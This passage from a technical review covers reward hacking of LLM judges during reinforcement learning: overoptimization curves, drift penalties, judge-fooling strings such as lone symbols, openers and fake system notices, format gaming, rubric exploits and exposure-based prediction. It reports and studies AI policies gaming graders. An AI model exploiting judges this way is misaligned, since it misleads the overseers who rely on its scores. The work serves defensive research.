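With these values, picking the best of 16 responses stays far below the peak, and reaching d = 5 would take too many samples to be practical. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. It also needed a much larger divergence for the same gain, so d can't be used to compare the two methods.

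Definitions of reward hacking differ on whether it occurs between 2.5 and 5. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, hacking starts at 2.5, where true quality begins to fall while the proxy is still rising. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) follows *Correlated Proxies* (2024) in using a definition under which a policy counts as hacking only if it ends up worse than the reference policy. Under that definition, hacking starts only after the curve passes 5.

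Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it held when they checked it at up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the decline was gentler, and more training data also helped. A policy with six billion parameters reached its peak at nearly the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about as wide. This is mildly reassuring about larger policies, but the researchers compared only two sizes. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

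Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold measure. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. It scored whole responses to prompts that included code and mathematics, and it selected and reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

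Their main addition concerns the amount of data used to build the proxy. The peak gold score grows slowly, in line with √(log M), where M is the number of labelled comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from about 2.5 to 3.6. A plain logarithm fits almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain. Their theory, which treats the quality of different responses as independent and normally distributed, also implies that the safe amount of drift grows with log M, so ten times as much data would allow only about 2.3 more nats.

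We can reasonably expect a rise followed by a fall for scored reasoning too, but the values of a and b won't carry over. The results on data apply most directly to judges that researchers train for the purpose, like the one Mang and colleagues built. A general-purpose model prompted to judge relevance has no comparable M.

### Errors at the start and errors further out

A judge may wrongly score traces that the starting policy already writes, or it may make errors only on traces unlike any that policy would write, and these two kinds of error need different checks.

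Suppose one in ten of the starting policy's traces merely restates the question, and the judge overrates them. An expert who marked a few hundred traces before training would notice the overrating. Now suppose that, a thousand steps later, the policy has begun to repeat the question forty times in a row. No trace in the expert's sample looked like that, so the earlier check can't show how the judge will score it. Finding the problem requires new checks on the policy's current output.

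Pan and colleagues describe this as a shift from interpolation to extrapolation, in which the changing policy produces text less and less like the examples the reward model learned from. Liu and colleagues report that many learned scorers, especially those that output only a number, become less accurate when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. They add that a scorer's accuracy on a fixed test may not predict how well it works in reinforcement learning. *Correlated Proxies* gives a traffic-control example in which the hacking policy stops cars indefinitely on the ramp to a motorway. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the proxy could work well on human driving without revealing the problem.

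Gao and colleagues use the same distinction to interpret their curves. They attribute the decline, and so most of the b term, to responses outside the proxy's training range. Their example is a proxy that has learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Noise-like errors, which are present from the start, reduce the a term instead.

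A policy can also hack a judge just by changing how often it writes familiar kinds of traces. If restatements make up 10% of its traces at the start of training and 95% at the end, each trace may still look like one the expert could have marked on the first day.

### Does an imperfect score still help?

Every measure is imperfect, but a flawed score can still improve a policy if training doesn't optimize it too far. The curve supports this, since the gold score stays above zero up to d = 5. So does the experiment by Mang and colleagues, where training on an imperfect judge of whole solutions more than doubled the share of AIME problems solved soundly.

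*Correlated Proxies* turns the reply into a theorem. Let r now be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the starting policy. Measure both gains in standard deviations, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance from that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the square root is 0.6, and the true gain is at least 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. If the policy must move to χ² = 4 for the same proxy gain, the square root becomes 1.2 and a true gain is no longer guaranteed. Limited optimisation of an imperfect proxy is therefore safe when the correlation is high and the proxy score rises a lot relative to how far the policy moves.

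The weak point is the correlation, which designers can't calculate without a gold measure and which could mislead them if they calculate it across many prompts. Easy questions tend to get both good traces and high scores, which would make a judge look accurate overall. But GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, and among the eight tank responses the correlation between score and correctness is −1. Training on groups like that would make the policy worse from the first update. Before using a relevance score, designers should probably check whether it tracks quality within groups.

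### Early stopping and drift penalties

When raising the proxy score helps at first, designers could keep the gain by stopping training when the true reward peaks. That peak is hard to find because the proxy score keeps rising past it. Designers who have a gold measure can check the policy at intervals and stop when the gold score starts to fall. Otherwise, they need some other bound on how wrong the proxy is. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a stopping rule for designers who know the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, treated as two vectors. The rule stops training before any true reward within that angle would decrease. It is so cautious that it may stop training while the policy is still improving, and designers with a new judge would have little basis for choosing the angle.

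Designers can also retrain the proxy during the run. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k equal stretches, and retraining the reward model on fresh data before each, raises the final gold score by b × d × log k. They extrapolated this from their curve and did not test it experimentally. Retraining reduces only the loss in the b term, not the errors in the a term.

The more common safeguard is a penalty for drift, which subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe its main purpose as keeping the policy close to the kind of output on which the reward model learned. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the formula for the best possible policy under such a penalty. For any two outputs x and y with proxy scores S(x) and S(y),

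p(x)/p(y) = p₀(x)/p₀(y) × exp((S(x) − S(y))/β)

where p₀ is the probability under the reference model. Suppose that model writes the padded trace 10% of the time and the correct calculation 90% of the time, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6. With β = 1 the padded trace ends up at 13%, with β = 0.1 at 69%, and with β = 0.05 at 98%. A stronger penalty limits the damage, but no penalty brings the share below the original 10%, because the formula contains nothing about true quality.

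The penalty also holds back good changes. In small-scale experiments, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found a setting where training by itself reduced hacking. Raising the penalty weight to 0.3 removed that benefit, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model's mix of good and bad accepted responses, which helps only if training would have made the mix worse.

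A relevance score capped at 1 avoids one extreme failure. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, so that a few outputs get enormous scores, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no drift from the original model and no real improvement. For example, if one response in a thousand scores 1,000, it adds about 1 to the average. With scores capped at 1, it adds at most 0.001. Their more encouraging theorem, in which loosening the penalty on drift lets true quality grow without limit, assumes that errors are independent of quality. A relevance bias violates that assumption if it is largest for traces that replace calculation with restatement.

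Drift penalties have helped little more than stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty, though they suspected that this result was sensitive to their training settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for a 14-billion-parameter language-model judge that gave verdicts without reasoning first. Policies trained with no penalty and with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 all showed similar hacking when assessed by a stronger judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from steering training towards regions where small changes to the policy's weights change the reward little, including on mathematics tasks scored by a judge.

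The size of a drift penalty also depends on how common an exploit was to begin with, and the penalty is weakest against tricks the policy already used often. If a policy goes from using a stock phrase in a fraction q of its traces to using it in all of them, and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is −log q. That is 1.6 nats for a phrase initially used in one trace in five, and 6.9 nats for one initially used in one trace in 1,000, which is slightly more than the distance to the peak in the worked example.

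## What judges accept that they should reject

A judge can be so biased that it accepts a response with no substantive content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this by accident when a training run collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*.

### Answers with no content

One team trained a policy with seven billion parameters on 30,000 questions. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read the question, the policy's response and a reference answer, then answered yes or no on whether the final answers matched. Early in the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply despite a drift penalty. The team then tested the trained policy on 5,000 new questions. For 94% of them, it wrote only the same two-word heading for a thought process, with nothing after it. Most of the other replies were single sentences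 promising to solve the problem. The judge marked about 90% of the 5,000 replies correct.

The researchers then tested ten such strings on a range of judges. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The other six were openers, phrases that announce a solution without giving any of it. They submitted each string as the complete response to every question in five test sets, so every acceptance was a mistake. The table gives the false-positive rate in per cent, averaged over the ten strings. The last column is the highest rate for any one string on any one test set.

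| Judge | General questions | Open-domain reasoning | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MATH (high-school maths) | AIME | Overall | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
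| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

A judge that does well on one subject or string can fail badly on another. Claude 4 Sonnet never accepted a blank space on the general questions, but it accepted one for 57.7% of the MATH problems. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to check answers, accepted one opener for 87% of the AIME problems but almost never accepted several other strings.

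The usual way of validating a judge, measuring its agreement with human annotators, would have missed these errors. On 500 ordinary responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.90. Ordinary responses contain an attempt at an answer, so agreement on them doesn't show how a judge treats a response without one.

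Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 Sonnet sometimes solved the problem itself and then compared the reference answer with its own solution, ignoring the response. The two would usually match, so the judge would accept any response. They suspect that other large models do the same. When they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On open-domain reasoning, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so there must be another cause there. Smaller models can be fooled too. Within the Qwen family, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter judges were harder to fool than those with 32 and 72 billion, but LLaMA3-8B was almost as easy to fool as LLaMA3-70B.

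Blocking known strings wouldn't help much. A search of about 1.5 million short sentences and words turned up new phrases similar in meaning to three of the openers, and GPT-4o accepted one of them for half of the GSM8K problems. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the false-acceptance rate for some judges and raised it for others.

### Training a judge to reject empty answers

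The last two rows of the table show the effect of adding negative examples to a judge's training data. Multi-sub RM is an existing judge, fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 examples of questions, references, responses and verdicts. Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM-7B from the same model on the same examples plus 20,000 negative ones. To make these, they asked GPT-4o-mini for step-by-step solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled it a wrong answer. A typical sentence states that we need to find the mode, median and average of some donations. The training data included none of the ten test strings, so Master-RM-7B's low rates show that it learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases.

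The repair didn't make the judge too strict on ordinary responses. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM. On the harder version of VerifyBench, a public test for judges that use reference answers, its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 82.5%.

But the negative examples explain less of the improvement than the headline result suggests. The average false-positive rate was 12.6% for the original Qwen2.5-7B, 1.1% for Multi-sub RM and 0.1% for Master-RM-7B, so most of the fall came before anyone added truncated sentences. The two fine-tuned judges also used a different prompt from the original model, which may explain part of the fall. The extra examples mainly reduced the remaining weak spots, such as an opener that Multi-sub RM accepted for 10.9% of the open-domain questions and Master-RM-7B accepted for 2.0%.

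More importantly, Zhao and colleagues report no training run with the repaired judge. Ten fixed strings are a much easier test than a policy that produces millions of responses and gets a reward for any that fool the judge. The negative examples also cover only the opening of a solution. Zhao and colleagues note that later phrases, such as those that signal reflection or self-checking, might fool judges too, but leave them for future work.

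The newest judge in the table, Claude 4 Sonnet, dates from May 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to how often judges from 2026 accept empty strings. The work on lists of criteria below shows that more recent judges still give responses undeserved credit, but it used ordinary responses rather than empty strings.

### A policy that learned to format

Empty strings are easy to notice once someone reads the output. Jinyan Su (2026) describes a less obvious case in *When the Judge Gets Played*. Su compared four reward mixtures on each of four models, in 16 training runs. One run trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HotpotQA questions alone. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise.

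Nothing unusual happened for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct jumped from about 30% to about 95% on HotpotQA and from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that were not used to train the run. None of the other 15 runs showed a similar jump.

At the end of training, Su took a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions and checked whether each response contained the reference answer or its significant words. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the responses correct, but only 6.7% of all the responses contained the reference. That means 47 acceptances, of which about 40 had no reference answer in them. On HotpotQA the figures were 50.7% and 16.0%. (Su doesn't explain why the sample gives 31.3% when the training curve reached about 95%.)

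Su ran the judge five times on the same responses, and at least 95% of them got the same grade every time. The errors were therefore bias, in the terms of the previous section, and not random noise.

The policy had changed its style. On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses contained headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% contained an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. Its responses were also longer and used more bold text and bullet points.

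To test whether the formatting was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to add headers, bullets and structure to several models' responses without changing the answers. The same judge then regraded them. Su repeated the test using GPT-5 as the rewriter. The table gives the percentage of answers marked correct.

| Model | Test set | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
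| Untrained Qwen3-4B | SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

The GPT-4o rewrite raised the untrained model's scores by 7 to 15 points, which suggests that GPT-4o gives structured answers higher scores. Su argues that the HotpotQA-trained model had little to gain because it already used the format the judge scored highest. Three of that model's four results fit this explanation, but on SimpleQA the rewrite raised its score by 10 points, nearly as much as it raised the untrained model's.

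GPT-4o and GPT-5 could also have corrected some answers while tidying them up, since both have far more factual knowledge than a model with four billion parameters. That would explain the larger gains from GPT-5. Su does not report how many responses contained the reference after rewriting, which would have settled the matter. Formatting probably did raise the scores, but by an uncertain amount. An invented "Key context" section is also more than formatting, because it gives the judge false claims that seem to support the answer.

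Su later replaced the judge's prompt and saw no more reward hacking. The old prompt was long, with worked examples, detailed rules for edge cases and three possible grades, and the judge sampled its verdicts with some randomness. The new prompt is five lines long and asks whether the two answers mean the same thing. It allows two grades, and the judge no longer samples its verdicts. Any one of these changes, or a combination of them, could have stopped the reward hacking.

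It's also possible that none of them did. Only one run in 16 went wrong with the old judge. At that rate, 20 more runs would all have been clean about 28% of the time, and Su doesn't say how many runs there were. Giving the old responses to the new judge would have been a more direct test, especially if Su had changed one setting at a time.

Wang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by planting biases in the judge, which lets them reproduce reward hacking reliably and identify when it starts. Their method can show how a given bias affects training, but not whether an ordinary judge has that bias.

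### Ticking off the criteria

Many designers try to make judging more reliable by giving the judge a list of specific criteria, or rubric, for each question. The judge decides whether the response meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge marks the response as meeting it and 0 if not. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that with a sum like this, a response can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones.

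Suppose a rubric for the tank problem has five equal criteria: the response mentions the tank's capacity, the pump, the leak, and that the leak works against the pump, and it calculates a net gain of 8 litres a minute. The padded trace from the first section, which contains no calculation, meets the first four, so a perfectly accurate judge gives it 0.8. A careless judge might give it 1, crediting the fifth criterion because the trace includes the statement that "we can determine the time required".

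In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) measured both problems, careless judging and incomplete criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. The judges marked whole responses, not separate reasoning traces. For the gold measure, a panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same criteria to the same responses.

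Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated how much of the policy's newly gained credit was for criteria that all three panel members said it hadn't met. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% without rising. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same increase under the weak judge, so using a more capable policy didn't prevent the problem.

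Scores on HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, support the panel's judgment. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached about 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

The wrongly credited criteria, 53,447 in all, fell into three groups of similar size:

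- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion asked for several things, and the judge settled for some of them.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge filled in a claim or a supporting reason that the response never gave.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The judge accepted a related idea, or checked only whether the response was on the right topic. Topic matching alone accounted for 21.1% of all the errors.

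The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Language models, including one from the panel, sorted the errors, so the exact percentages are less certain than they look.

Newer judges make fewer such errors. On responses from the untrained policy, GPT-5 gave credit that the panel's majority rejected in 4.4% of its verdicts on medical criteria and 4.1% on science criteria, compared with 10.3% and 19.8% for GPT-4o-mini. These are shares of all verdicts, including those on criteria the response did meet, so the false-positive rates as this report defines them must be higher.

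The panel is an imperfect gold standard. On other responses, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the 15% to 28% that the panel rejected when GPT-OSS-120B was the judge may reflect disagreement between equally good judges. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger because that model agreed with the experts less often.

Consulting three large models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning sign that doesn't need them. They put the criteria in the policy's prompt, let it write responses, and measured how much the probability of those responses fell when the criteria were removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. The measure tracked the panel's scores closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and reached its best point within 100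 steps of theirs. The weak judge's own score kept rising until the end of training or very close to it, so it gave no sign that training should stop earlier.

### When the criteria leave out relevance

A stronger judge did not solve the problem of incomplete criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it was given the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it was not.

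| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in the criteria was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. Adding material was the easiest way to raise the score, and the responses became 2.8 times as long. The researchers present this as a correlation and have not tried changing the weights.

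The instructions for the second comparison probably made the decline look larger than it was. Under them, the panel had to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response, and the relevance scale counted padding as a fault. Longer responses therefore lost points for both conciseness and relevance. Even so, a policy can evidently earn more credit for covering a topic while its responses become less focused on the question.

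### What carries over to relevance scores

None of these three teams had a judge score the reasoning trace on its own. A relevance judge has to read the question, so it can't be protected by removing the question from the prompt, which nearly eliminated Qwen2.5-72B's errors in mathematics. But it would probably give a colon a low score, since a colon isn't about anything. Text that is about the question but does nothing to answer it is a greater danger.

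| Feature of the trace | Closest evidence | Status for relevance scores |
|---|---|---|
| Echoing the question | No direct measurement in these studies | Inferred |
| Topical vocabulary | Topic matching caused 21.1% of wrong credits in whole responses (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Measured for responses, inferred for traces |
| Visible structure | Rewriting raised the untrained model's scores by 7 to 15 points (Su) | Measured for answers, with a possible confound; inferred for traces |
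| Claims of having checked | Reported in whole responses, without a measured effect | Inferred |

The evidence is strongest for judges accepting topical vocabulary. The judges in the rubric study had a specific claim to look for and still gave credit for the general topic. A judge with a relevance prompt often has nothing more specific than the topic to look for, so giving credit for it, which was an error in that study, may be a fair reading of the prompt.

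The same problem affects echoing, and it makes the repaired judge hard to copy. Zhao and colleagues were right to label a sentence stating that we need to find the mode, median and average as wrong, because it is not an answer, but it is relevant. Training a relevance judge to reject such sentences would teach it to penalise text for being on topic. They would be better negative examples for a soundness score, which can require the trace to make progress towards an answer.

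CoRA gives structure a small weight, but this may not remove the judge's bias towards it, because neat headings could also raise the judge's scores for inferences or use of evidence.

Mahmoud and colleagues cite work by Yun He and others in which policies fooled judges working from criteria by adding long evaluations of their own responses. A claim to have checked the work is harder to dismiss in a reasoning trace, because real checking is part of good reasoning. A judge can tell a real check from an empty claim only if the trace shows the check, for example by multiplying 8 by 30 to get back to 240.

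Designers could test how a judge responds to all four features before training. They would add one feature to each trace in a set, without changing the calculation, and score both versions with that judge. A rule or a human reader should confirm that the steps and the answer are unchanged, which would close the loophole in Su's test. The designers would then compare the change in score with the usual spread of scores among responses to the same question, where even a slight bias can decide the ranking. The feature a policy would exploit first also depends on how often it already writes each one.

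## How training finds a judge's weakness

Training reinforces only responses that the policy has sampled, so a judge that accepts a lone colon does no damage if the policy never writes one. Tests of a judge on its own, like the ten strings that Zhao and colleagues tried, measure how the judge reacts to those strings but not whether a policy would write them.

### Exposure

An exploit's *propensity* is how often the policy writes it before training starts, and its false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts it. Its *exposure* is the product of the two. Exposure times the number of responses per step is the average number of times the exploit earns a reward in an early step.

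Suppose a run samples 256 responses per step, eight for each of 32 prompts. The starting policy outputs only a colon in one of every 10,000 responses, and the judge accepts 90% of those. The policy also restates the question without solving it in 2% of its responses, and the judge accepts half of those.

- **Colon:** 256 × 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.023 rewards per step, or one every 43 steps
- **Restatement:** 256 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2.56 rewards per step

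The model being trained receives about 110 rewards for restatements by the time it receives its first for the colon. In practice the gap would be larger, because each reward makes restatements more common. Yet the colon would look like the more serious flaw in a test of the judge alone.

### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which flaw a policy will exploit first. They used 14 kinds of empty answer that had fooled judges in earlier research, including lone symbols, random characters, opening phrases, bare claims that the answer is correct, and fake system notices telling the grader to approve. The judges scored extracted answers, not reasoning.

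Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, fitted any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, training would have produced only about 0.03 rewards per step from them. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with empty ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these percentages across three starting policies so that every pattern appeared once at each percentage. This made the policy's tendency to produce a pattern largely independent of how readily the judges accepted it.

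For each run, the researchers measured propensity from 4,000 sampled responses and false-positive rates from 471 problems, then trained the policy for 300 steps. They counted a pattern as exploited if the share of test responses that used it, were wrong and still passed the judge rose by at least five percentage points and stayed at least that high for two checks in a row.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The table shows how often each measure ranked the first exploited pattern highest. The last column covers the 24 runs with the four main judges. It gives the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one, where chance is 0.5.

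| Measure | First exploited pattern ranked highest | Exploited ranked above unexploited |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern the policy exploited had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate. But the false-positive rate alone predicts well whether the policy will exploit a pattern at all. Exposure adds most to predicting which pattern the policy will exploit first.

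A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a misleading predictor of whether policies would exploit it, scoring 0.379. One judge, fine-tuned to verify answers, was 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. But it accepted a lone opening brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one.

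The 12 successful runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are weaker evidence than they look. Lyu and colleagues then trained six more policies, each with two patterns that made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They chose the pairs so that exposure would rank the two patterns differently from one of its two factors. The table shows one run from each of the three pairs.

| Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Rewards per step | Exploited from step |
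|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of "advanced algorithms" | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| Claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | never |
| | | | | |
| Opening brace | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| Heading for a thought process | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
| | | | | |
| Claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
| Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | never |

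Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would take hold in all six runs, and it predicted the timing reasonably well. In the main runs, the number of steps before onset was roughly 280 divided by the expected rewards per step, so doubling the exposure halved the wait. Onset in the six later runs fell within the predicted range, but earlier than its centre. A simple explanation is that a pattern needs a few hundred rewards to take hold, so the one rewarded most often does so first.

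The three control runs, which had no planted patterns, showed no exploitation, but they may have been too short to reveal it. By the same formula, onset at the policy's natural rate of at most 0.03 rewards per step would take about 11,000 steps, close to the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's whole run. That extrapolation goes far beyond the data, but 300 steps without exploitation are still weak evidence about a long run.

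The experiment was also limited to one small policy, one algorithm without a drift penalty, maths problems with integer answers, and exploits the researchers already knew how to detect. Exploitation rose from none of 112 combinations of run and pattern at the lowest dose to seven of 112 at the highest, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance after correction. Recent judges also differ greatly. Qwen3.6-35B accepted an opening brace on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted no string on more than 1.5%, so the researchers didn't train against it.

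The artificial seeding may matter less for scored reasoning. A policy rarely answers a maths problem with a brace, but ordinary models often restate a question before solving it. If a judge overrates restatements, training can reinforce them without anyone first fine-tuning the policy to produce them.

### Patches and takeovers

To block a known exploit, Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with an added rule that rejected one pattern.

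In two runs, the patch blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate. This made no important difference, because the policy had been exploiting a different pattern and did so again. In the other two, the patch blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first, and the policy found another. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

Exposure, recorded in advance, correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate alone predicted it in none. In the fourth run, exposure predicted the fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. But that judge accepted 26% of all the starting policy's responses, so a notice did hardly better than an average response, and GRPO reinforces only responses that score above the average.

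A refined score allows for this. With p for propensity, f for the false-positive rate and q for the judge's average acceptance rate, it is

p × (f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

The part after p is 0.04/0.44, or about 0.09, for the system notice and about 1.46 for a pattern the judge accepts 90% of the time. In the main runs, the refined score separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did (0.993 against 0.974), but it also missed that fourth run.

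Because each response is compared with the average, the policy can switch from one exploit to another during training. In the run in the table where the policy began to exploit the opening brace at step 40, the judge at first accepted about a fifth of all responses, so a brace, with a 69% chance of acceptance, did much better than average. Once braces filled most groups, the average acceptance rate was close to 69%, and a brace no longer had an advantage. The heading for a thought process, accepted 86% of the time, still had one, and by step 300 it had replaced the brace.

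Six runs had a later exploit of this kind, and in all six it had a higher false-positive rate than the first exploit. But a later exploit can take over only if the policy is still sampling it. In another run, the pattern with the higher false-positive rate disappeared from the policy's output before this could happen. Designers who measure exposure only once can therefore predict the first exploit but not the final one.

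### Why hard prompts matter

Half of the runs with the four main judges used hard problems, which the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and half used easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. The policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems.

| | Hard problems | Easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's accuracy before fine-tuning | 16.6% | 76.1% |
| Responses that vulnerable judges accepted early in training | 19–23% | 61–67% |
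| Advantage of an accepted response | 1.7–2.0 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Runs with exploitation | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The formula in the first section, √(7(1 − q) / (8q)), gives the advantages. On a hard problem most honest attempts fail, so an accepted exploit may be the only success in its group. Lyu and colleagues put the exploit's advantage at about 2.6 times what it would be on an easy problem.

Whether training reinforces an exploit also depends on how often the judge rejects it. Suppose the judge accepts a pattern 60% of the time. If it accepts 21% of all responses, the refined score gives the pattern an average advantage of about 0.96. If it accepts 64% of all responses, the average advantage is about −0.08, and training discourages the pattern. This may be why patterns with up to 9.4 expected rewards per step never took hold on the easy problems.

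The judges accepted the same share of empty answers, 14.7%, on hard and easy problems. The two sets came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the effect. The effect would remain even if the algorithm did not divide by the standard deviation, because an accepted response would still get an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems and less than 0.4 on easy ones.

Evidence from coding is consistent with this. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that including easier problems in training could reduce hacking by a policy able to overwrite its own tests. Harder tasks may also make models more inclined to cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models cheated more often at puzzles such as Wordle as the puzzles got harder, though this was an evaluation without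 training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), however, models already trained to cheat did so less on a harder coding benchmark. The paper suggests that the harder tasks made cheating more difficult to carry out. That would do little to protect a relevance judge, because restating a hard question takes no more skill than restating an easy one.

A problem's difficulty probably affects soundness scores more than relevance scores. Failed attempts at a hard problem usually contain faulty steps, so a polished but empty trace could score higher than they do on soundness. But those attempts can still be entirely relevant, and then the group's average relevance score stays high and the empty trace gains less.

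### How a policy discovers a planted bias

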